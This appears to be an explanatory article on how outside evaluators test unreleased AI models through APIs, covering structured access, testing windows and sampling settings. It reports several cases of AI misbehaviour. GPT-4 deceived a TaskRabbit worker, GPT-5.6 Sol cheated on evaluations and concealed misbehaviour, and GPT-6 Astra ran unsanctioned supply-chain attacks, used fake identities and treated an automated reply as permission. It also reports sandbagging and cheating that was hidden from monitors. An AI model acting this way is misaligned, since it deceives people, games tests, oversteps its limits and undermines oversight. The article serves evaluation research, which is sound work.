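# Testing Unreleased AI Models Through an API Instead of Sharing Their Weights

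## Two ways to let outsiders test an unreleased model

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for abilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Some also invite outside evaluators, including nonprofits, private firms, university groups and government institutes. A developer can give these evaluators access in two ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and let them send requests through an application programming interface (API), or it can share the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The choice affects which harms evaluators can find and what risks the test itself creates, since a copy of a dangerous model is hazardous wherever it is stored.

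### What changes hands

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines the parts of a model separately. The architecture is the code that sets out the model's layers and the connections between them. The weights are the numerical values that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these values repeatedly until the model performs better. Inference code runs the trained model.

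Most of the cost of building a model goes into training it to find the weights. Seger and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 70B, whose weights Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. The weights take up about 129 gigabytes, and anyone who has them could run the model on two rented graphics processors for roughly $4 an hour. The code to run a model is easy to write, so anyone with the weights and the architecture has a working model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose.

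With an API, the file of weights stays with the developer. An API is an agreed format in which one program can request a service from another. The evaluator's program sends a text to the developer's server, together with a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The server runs the model on the text and returns the output, and it may also return further data, depending on the developer's settings.

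Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguishes between a model as information and a model as a tool. A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. It is also a tool when run on a suitable computer, where it can finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

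### Public release, private transfer and inspection on site

The phrase "sharing weights" covers three arrangements whose risks differ a great deal.

In a public release, the developer puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download. Many people call such models open-source, but "open-weight" is more exact. Seger and colleagues point out that Meta called Llama 2 open-source even though its licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A public release brings in the largest number of testers, but it cannot serve as a test before release, because everyone can download the model as soon as the first outside tester can.

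In a private transfer, named evaluators download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Seger and colleagues call this gated download. The evaluators can do whatever their skills and computers allow without the developer seeing it, so the developer has to rely on their honesty and the security of their machines. People usually cite Meta's LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, as a warning. Meta approved researchers case by case, and a week later the weights had leaked onto the public internet. But Meta was supplying researchers in general, not a few evaluators under contract, so the leak is better evidence of how easily weights spread than of how far professional testers can be trusted.

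The third arrangement is inspection on the developer's premises. Evaluators study the weights, or the values that the model computes from them, while the weights file stays on the developer's machines. They can have white-box access, meaning that they read and change the model's internal values, without holding a copy of the model. Other industries have long used such visits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions escorts, personnel screening and on-site rooms for reviewing documents. OpenAI agreed to something similar in autumn 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from the evaluation firm Goodfire will work at OpenAI and analyse models there during training.

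### Taking access back

A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them. People who have downloaded the file can keep using it and share it with others, and nobody tracks the copies. If the developer finds a flaw and releases a safer version, Seger and colleagues observe, it cannot make anyone switch. Users of ordinary software often neglect updates even though the updates benefit them. A safety update to an AI model often removes something the old version could do, so people who want that function have a reason to keep the old file.

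A private transfer has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Shevlane notes that the donor of information cannot later change their mind. The developer can ask an evaluator to delete its copy, or require this by contract, but has no direct way to check that the evaluator did so.

With API access, every use of the model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can see the requests, limit their number, change the rules, switch off an ability that turns out to be dangerous, or cancel the key. It can also issue accounts that expire automatically when a test ends, a practice Charnock and colleagues borrow from security rules in other fields.

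Cancelling a key stops further use of the model but does not erase the answers an evaluator has already saved. With enough saved answers, a user could train a new model to imitate the original, which is one reason Shevlane suggests quotas on requests. The developer can also shut out an evaluator within minutes for no better reason than disliking their findings. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights would not face that problem.

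### Structured access and the alternatives to open weights

Shevlane wrote when AI researchers were debating "publication norms", meaning which models and code to publish and which to withhold. He thought this question was too narrow. Withholding some of the information works for facts, such as a patient's records, because one can share some items and not others, but it works badly for software with both good and harmful uses, because a user knows either too little to run the software or enough to do anything with it.

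His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot by researchers at Microsoft. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot did not work as released, but some users found substitute code online and got it working.

Shevlane's alternative, structured access, was to control how people interact with a model instead of the flow of information about it. Its use controls govern who may use the model and for what, and its controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those rules by retraining the model or building another like it. He judged that both kinds work best when the model stays in the cloud, and he gave OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers could reach through an API, as an early example.

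Most of Shevlane's chapter concerns ordinary users, but it also proposes a way for outsiders to test models. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings could upload an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access leaves too much power with developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum of access for outside researchers. This reply is sound but limited, because it makes the value of structured access for testing depend on rules that the technology itself does not provide.

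Seger and colleagues start from an argument made by supporters of open-source AI, that publishing a model lets a large and varied community examine it and hold its maker to account. They agree that this benefit is real and consider whether less risky methods could provide it. Whether they can depends on the kind of fault in the model.

Discrete bugs, such as an interface glitch or a leak of user data, are fairly easy to fix in-house, and a developer can pay members of the public to report them. Behaviours that nobody expected and that the developers do not understand are more difficult. A large pool of testers helps with these. Some appear only after someone has modified the weights, so evaluators need to be able to experiment with fine-tuning.

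Seger and colleagues list several substitutes for publication:

- releasing a series of increasingly large versions through an API and watching how people use each one;
- giving selected auditors deeper access, by gated download or through a special "research API" with more generous fine-tuning;
- building up a community of professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses;
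- paying bounties to members of the public who report safety failures.

The evidence for these methods was thin in 2023. OpenAI's early bounty trial for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but the company said they revealed little that its own red-teamers hadn't already noticed. Seger and colleagues also acknowledged that developers who choose their own auditors can pick friendly ones. They concluded that sending requests to a model is enough for much red-teaming and most benchmark tests. Fine-tuning is possible through an API if the developer permits it, but research on a model's internal workings needs full or nearly full access.

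### What a harm assessment asks

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to know. Dangerous capability assessment examines what the model can do, propensity assessment examines what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, and safeguard testing examines whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to break them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that the British defence institute RUSI published with support from Google, uses these terms and adds "human uplift", or how far a model helps malicious people carry out harmful tasks in practice. Human uplift can be treated as a capability question with a person included in the experiment.

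To test capability, testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network. To test propensity, they look for behaviour such as deceiving the user or secretly sabotaging a task. To test safeguards, they write requests meant to trick the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse.

Answering the questions requires different versions of the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer for the public, but also makes it harder to measure what the model could do if it complied. Beth Barnes, who led one of the first groups of external evaluators, explained in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that when a model fails to do something harmful, a tester can't tell from the failure alone whether it refused or lacked the ability. A developer who wants all three questions answered may therefore have to provide a version with few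 safeguards as well as the one it intends to sell.

### The tests of GPT-4

In the first large case of outside testing, OpenAI gave testers more than one version of GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts that month and released the model in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education had access to early versions with minimal safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development.

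Testers researching questions relevant to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons finished sooner with GPT-4 than with search engines, sometimes by several hours, but they could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. The cybersecurity experts found that the model could explain some weaknesses in computer code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI did not present the exercise as comprehensive, and it acknowledged that its choice of mostly Western, highly educated testers had probably influenced what they looked for.

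In the best-known part of the exercise, Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI-safety organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which meant getting money and computing power, setting up copies of itself and avoiding being shut down. The arrangement shows how much testers can do without the weights. Barnes described a program on a cloud server that sent requests to the API, while the weights were on a different server. If the model's reply contained a command, the program carried it out, so the model could act on a computer as well as answer questions. One task was to install an open-source language model on a new server, presumably as a stand-in for GPT-4's own weights, which were not accessible.

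The team had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person did the browsing, following the model's instructions about what to click. In one trial, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether the sender was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

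ARC nevertheless found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. OpenAI cautioned that ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Barnes's team tried to make up for the lack of fine-tuning by hand. Sometimes a person picked the most promising of several options the model produced, or corrected a particular type of mistake to see whether the model would then succeed. These measures give some margin of safety, but they rest on the testers' guesses about what training would have fixed. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

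Using an API did not make either reservation inevitable. OpenAI could have connected ARC to the final model in the same way as to the earlier ones, and by the end of 2023 it was letting customers fine-tune a smaller model, GPT-3.5, through an API. The case is therefore weak evidence that evaluators need a copy of the weights, but much better evidence that the terms of access can determine how useful a test is.

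Barnes's team became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Three months later its policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready", though governments and companies were already basing plans on these tests. By January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google included outside tests in their risk assessments before release, but evaluators often had only days for the work and could see only the model's outputs. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's agreements of autumn 2026 cover METR and two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as Goodfire.

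## How a pre-release API test runs and how long it lasts

METR published an account, with dates, of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The work took about two weeks and ran into several of the problems that can disrupt such tests, including a late change of model.

### Agreement, key and questions

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will study and what it may publish. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and studied only two dangers: that AI systems might speed up AI research more than tenfold, and that they might replicate autonomously, which ARC had tested for in GPT-4. METR did not assess biological weapons, persuasion or whether the model had harmful aims. It also left out sabotage of the developer's own work, which it had assessed for GPT-5, because a convincing assessment might need much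 closer cooperation with OpenAI. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers supply the access and the tokens, the pieces of text by which they measure use.

Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct. Nobody will test for a danger that the agreement leaves out, and an evaluator that lets the developer control publication agrees to this before knowing what it will find.

The developer then issues a key and an endpoint, the address on its servers where a particular version of the model answers requests. METR got its first endpoint on 4 November. On 5 November it got another, which showed the model's reasoning, and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions that testing alone could not settle, such as whether training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning and whether OpenAI knew of tools that would drastically improve its performance. OpenAI answered the most critical questions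 on 10 November. METR assumed the answers were true and did not verify them.

### Fitting the software to the API

To test a model as an agent, evaluators need a program called a scaffold, like the one Barnes's team wrote for GPT-4, and it has to work with the API. OpenAI's API for this model had no setting for requesting several answers to one prompt, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action, presumably because it had to send the same text repeatedly. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever allowed, and found that the model gained little beyond 5 million.

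With budgets this large, a test can run into rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. METR's two main groups of tasks took 385 attempts. If every attempt had used its full budget, the total would have been about 12 billion tokens, or roughly 860,000 a minute for ten days. Most attempts presumably used far less, but an ordinary customer's limit could still make a test run past the end of the window or force the evaluator to make fewer attempts.

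A poorly chosen scaffold can also make a model look weaker than it is. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and got less than half the score it got with its own scaffold. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough.

Trial runs should expose problems such as dropped connections before they affect the results. If the connection fails halfway through a long task, the evaluator may record a failure that had nothing to do with the model's ability. Trial runs can also reveal faulty tasks. METR read many of the failed attempts by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent did not have.

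### Main runs and a late change of model

In the main runs, METR gave the model 170 software tasks, ranging from steps that take a person seconds to research projects that take hours. It had estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly from contractors who had done the work. From the successes and failures it calculated a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The method fits a curve of roughly this form:

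p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The result was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, which did not change METR's conclusion.

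METR also wanted to know about later models, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally before releasing it. It projected the growth of OpenAI's time horizons six months ahead, assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too low for either danger. The projection assumed no sudden breakthrough, and an evaluator with API access to one model can do little to check that assumption.

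The model changed while METR was working. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and on 11 November METR learned that it was the final one. On 12 November METR received a warning that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. Apart from some work on the early checkpoint, all the results in the report date from after that warning. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on 14 November.

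### Checking the transcripts

Models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test program instead of solving the task, so scores can mislead until someone reads what the model did. METR had another model, GPT-5, screen the 385 attempts for cheating. It flagged 27, and human reviewers judged that 14 of those were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The screening had caught 95% of known cases in an earlier collection, so it may have missed a few.

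METR could not examine the model's reasoning as widely. It checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, from two checkpoints, for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It found none but warned that the sample was very small.

### The draft and the developer's review

The evaluator usually sends preliminary findings to the developer before publishing. This lets the developer correct errors, remove secrets and, if the findings are bad enough, delay the release. METR delivered its interim results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, which left OpenAI little time to decide on a delay before it released the model on 7 August.

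METR's Lucas Sato later listed what it had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim results. He wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, but readers cannot check this because the redacted material is confidential.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, did not produce a firm number even though METR had fairly generous access. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with its usual restrictions removed, both through the API. It also let METR read the raw chain of thought, supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

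In January, METR (2026) had expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The expansion was meant to give tighter estimates for the strongest models, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

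The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as equal to doing the work, and it puts the estimate far beyond the task lengths the set can measure reliably. Leaving them out left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more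 than five years of full-time work. Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success instead of failure had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about an hour.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable evidence, but part of it came from the model's developer.

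A copy of the weights would not have solved the problem, because the model would have cheated on the same tasks on METR's own computers. It might have helped to have more time to fix the exploited tasks, change the instructions and run the tasks again. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Capabilities can also be hard to measure after release, when access is no longer the obstacle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models and reported that the models' capabilities were getting harder to measure.

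### Who approved the findings, and what the test could not settle

METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides informally understood that the review would look only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

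METR also described a question that this kind of test cannot answer. OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed what it had done, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. One objection is that catching clumsy misbehaviour is weak evidence that a company can catch skilful misbehaviour. METR partly accepted this, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

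METR argued that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from one that has learned to evade monitoring. The weights alone would let an evaluator study the model, but they contain no record of how OpenAI's monitoring performed or which incidents it missed.

### Claude Opus 5.5: a narrower test

Three months later, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

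According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR saw moderate gains over the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 but no sudden leap. On long tasks, METR noticed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

The narrower scope made the job manageable in two weeks, but it meant METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. As usual, the agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. It appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

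Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that external testing was consistent with the company's own assessment of the model's research abilities. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the evaluator relies mainly on information from the developer. METR did so in its test of Claude Mythos 5.1, also published in September 2026, according to its summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added only three tasks of its own, during ten business days of API access with visible reasoning.

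Even with so few tasks, METR found that Mythos 5.1 did much better than earlier models at the training competition, where it could measure its progress continuously, but remained below expert level on the two tasks that required more judgement. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on tasks similar to the competition, which would make the strong result less informative about its research ability in general.

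### How long evaluators get

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing periods with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the table uses miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. The release date of GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The other testing periods come from METR's reports and summaries. METR gave no dates for its access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

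| Model and release date | Evaluator | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks; first checkpoint on 10 July | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week; early version on 22 September | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks; first checkpoint on 4 November | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | miclchen |
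| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Eight days, 2 to 9 April | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | METR |

The figures are not strictly comparable because some show how long the evaluator worked and others how long it had access. An evaluator that gets a model a week before release may have to finish well before the week is over. Many developers do not publish testing periods, so the table may not represent the industry. Even so, none of these evaluations lasted the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests of serious risk.

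METR seems to have been given more time to test models since early 2025. It had seven days with GPT-4.5 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to miclchen. In the table, every METR testing window lasted at least two weeks. The government institutes had a week or less for both Anthropic models listed.

### What fits into a week

A week is enough to run tests that already exist and need little human judgement. SecureBio ran its biology evaluations on two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days. A few days is also enough for some red-teaming. According to miclchen, the US centre's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

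New experiments take longer because the evaluator has to see how the model behaves, design a test, check that it measures the right thing, and run it. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected this work to take significant time. Studies of human uplift take even longer because researchers must recruit people and watch them work with and without the model.

Very long tasks are also hard to fit into a pre-release test. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours each. People had to score the results by hand, and METR managed only two attempts at each project with the later checkpoint and three with the early one. The model failed every time, though in one attempt it came closer than GPT-5 had.

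Studying a developer's defences takes weeks even with inside access. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, in which testers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

Lack of time can bias results in either direction. An evaluator that has no time to improve its scaffold or try other prompts will probably underestimate what the model can do. One that has no time to read transcripts may overestimate it. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, would have been about an hour higher if it had counted the model's cheating as success. More time can also come too late to matter if the developer has already fixed the release date.

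### Why developers allow so little time

Developers publish little about why they give testers so little time. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as quoted by miclchen, that the external testers had worked at "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", but these phrases don't explain the hurry. Reluctance to show an unreleased model to outsiders cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing it.

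The release date is the most obvious pressure to keep the test short. A finished model earns nothing from the public until it is released, and a competitor may release a better one in the meantime. This helps explain short test windows but is a weaker justification for them, because the developer chooses the date and could plan for a longer test.

Staff time is a more practical limit. Engineers have to set up endpoints and fix errors, researchers answer questions about training, and lawyers read the report. OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical questions on METR's checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, half the time between METR's first access and its preliminary report. The developer and evaluator could start some of this work before the model is ready by agreeing on terms and reusing the same connection for each new model.

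The final model does not exist until shortly before release, which is the hardest constraint on testing. An evaluator can have more time with an early version or less time with the version the public will use. ARC worked with an early version of GPT-4. A sensible compromise is to set up software and find faulty tasks on an early checkpoint, then repeat the important measurements on the final model. METR did much the same with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but because of the bug warning, it had only two days between starting its new runs and sending OpenAI a draft.

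## What an API can be set up to give evaluators

The tests an evaluator can run in ten business days of API access depend on which requests the developer's server accepts and what it returns. Ordinary customers send text and get text back, but an evaluator may also get access to versions of the model that the public never sees, the probabilities it used to choose each word of an answer, or the intermediate numbers it computed.

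Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, made an early attempt to find out how much of this access researchers need. They distinguished five kinds: sampling from a model (sending prompts and reading replies), fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal values, modifying those values, and a "meta" category for training data, snapshots from training, related models and facts about how the developer built the model. They reviewed 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 and interviewed 12 researchers.

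Of the 15 papers that evaluated models, five studied them only through an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how models work inside, relied only on an API. The interviewees thought prompts and replies were enough for many evaluations at the time, but they wanted later ones to go beyond observing behaviour. Counting published papers probably understates the demand for deeper access, because projects abandoned for lack of access don't produce papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access was a main factor in which projects they took on.

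Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would offer fine-tuning, a choice of sampling methods, the model's scores for possible words, families of related models and more information about each model. It would also keep old versions available, since nobody can repeat a test on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

### Different versions of the model

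At minimum, a developer can give evaluators the product that the public uses. The evaluator sends a prompt and receives whatever the safeguards let through. This requires almost nothing extra from the developer, and it can catch flaws in the surrounding software that testing the model alone would miss. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

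Testing the public product doesn't reliably show what a model could do without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that the product's rate limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

If the developer also offers earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, the evaluator can choose which one answers a request. An early checkpoint might do something dangerous that the final model seems unable to do. Later training may have removed the ability or only taught the model not to show it, and an evaluator who had seen only the final model would not know to ask. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, published by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends giving outsiders access to checkpoints so that they can study how abilities and behaviour develop. The developer then has to keep several models running and protect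 each one. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and has tightened the controls on who can access them.

A helpful-only version of a model has no refusal training, so it tries to carry out dangerous requests. This avoids the problem Barnes described in the GPT-4 tests, where a tester cannot tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. The developer has to make or keep such a version and run it, even though it will help anyone who has the API key. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it to prepare a cyberattack.

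### Safety classifiers switched off

Even a helpful-only model can look incapable if a safety classifier blocks its answers. The developer can switch off the classifiers for an evaluator's account, so that the evaluator receives the replies that the classifiers would have blocked. If the model is the one the public will use, it is still trained to refuse, so the evaluator can study the model's behaviour separately from the classifiers'.

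For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards that protect the public version, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. It cautioned that the results measured only one layer of protection.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can disable developers' cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner. AISI says the public does not get models in this configuration. It tested GPT-6 Astra with them disabled before release and published the results on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

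AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack software outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. In some runs GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then narrowed the instructions to named local systems, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

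With the classifiers off, AISI could measure what the model tended to do without external safeguards. Had they been on, a low rate of attacks would have been hard to interpret, because either the model's restraint or the filter could have caused it. Because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, the 29.2% does not estimate how often the version customers use would complete such an attack. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

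GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who saw only the messages, and not the reasoning, might have put the attack down to an honest misunderstanding.

AISI has also disabled safeguards to measure capability. In a test it reported in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra tried to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as the models' minimum capabilities.

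That holds for this network but not necessarily for real ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders. A fault in its router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Switching off classifiers removes one reason evaluators might underestimate a model, but they can still overestimate it if the test is easier than the real task.

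The main drawback of this setting is that there is one fewer safeguard if something goes wrong. In another AISI test in July 2026, agents that had internet access and no classifiers running took action against real people and organisations.

### Reasoning, sampling and scores

Some settings leave the model unchanged but return more than the finished answer. If the developer provides the raw chain of thought, an evaluator who sends an ordinary prompt receives the model's full reasoning along with the reply. The reasoning can show whether a model that failed a task planned to fail or tried and got stuck. The setting is technically simple because the server has already produced the text. Developers presumably hesitate to offer it because a competitor could use detailed reasoning to train an imitation of the model.

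Finding no suspicious reasoning in a model's chain of thought is weaker evidence than finding some. AISI has found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, it was able to.

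Control of sampling lets the evaluator change how the model picks its words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The server converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, T, determines how strongly the draw favours the highest scores:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j

Here z(i) is the logit of token i and p(i) is its probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 2, and the other begins a dangerous answer and has a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, the dangerous answer has a probability of about 12%. This rises to 27% at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 2% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the token with the highest logit, so the evaluator would never see the dangerous answer.

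The evaluator sends a temperature with the prompt and receives text sampled at that temperature. This makes evaluators less likely to miss a harmful answer that the model rarely gives at the default setting. High temperatures also make text less coherent, so evaluators have to try several settings. This control is easy for developers to offer, and Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all offered some choice of sampling methods. But developers do not always offer every option, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

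Log-probabilities show the evaluator how likely the model was to choose a given token. The server might return them for each token it chose, for the few most likely alternatives as well, or for particular tokens that the evaluator asks about. The evaluator can then see the small probability of a harmful continuation that the model almost never picks, and can get a steadier estimate from fewer answers. Some arrangements return the logits themselves. Developers mainly worry that outsiders can use these figures to work out trade secrets, such as the size of a model's layers.

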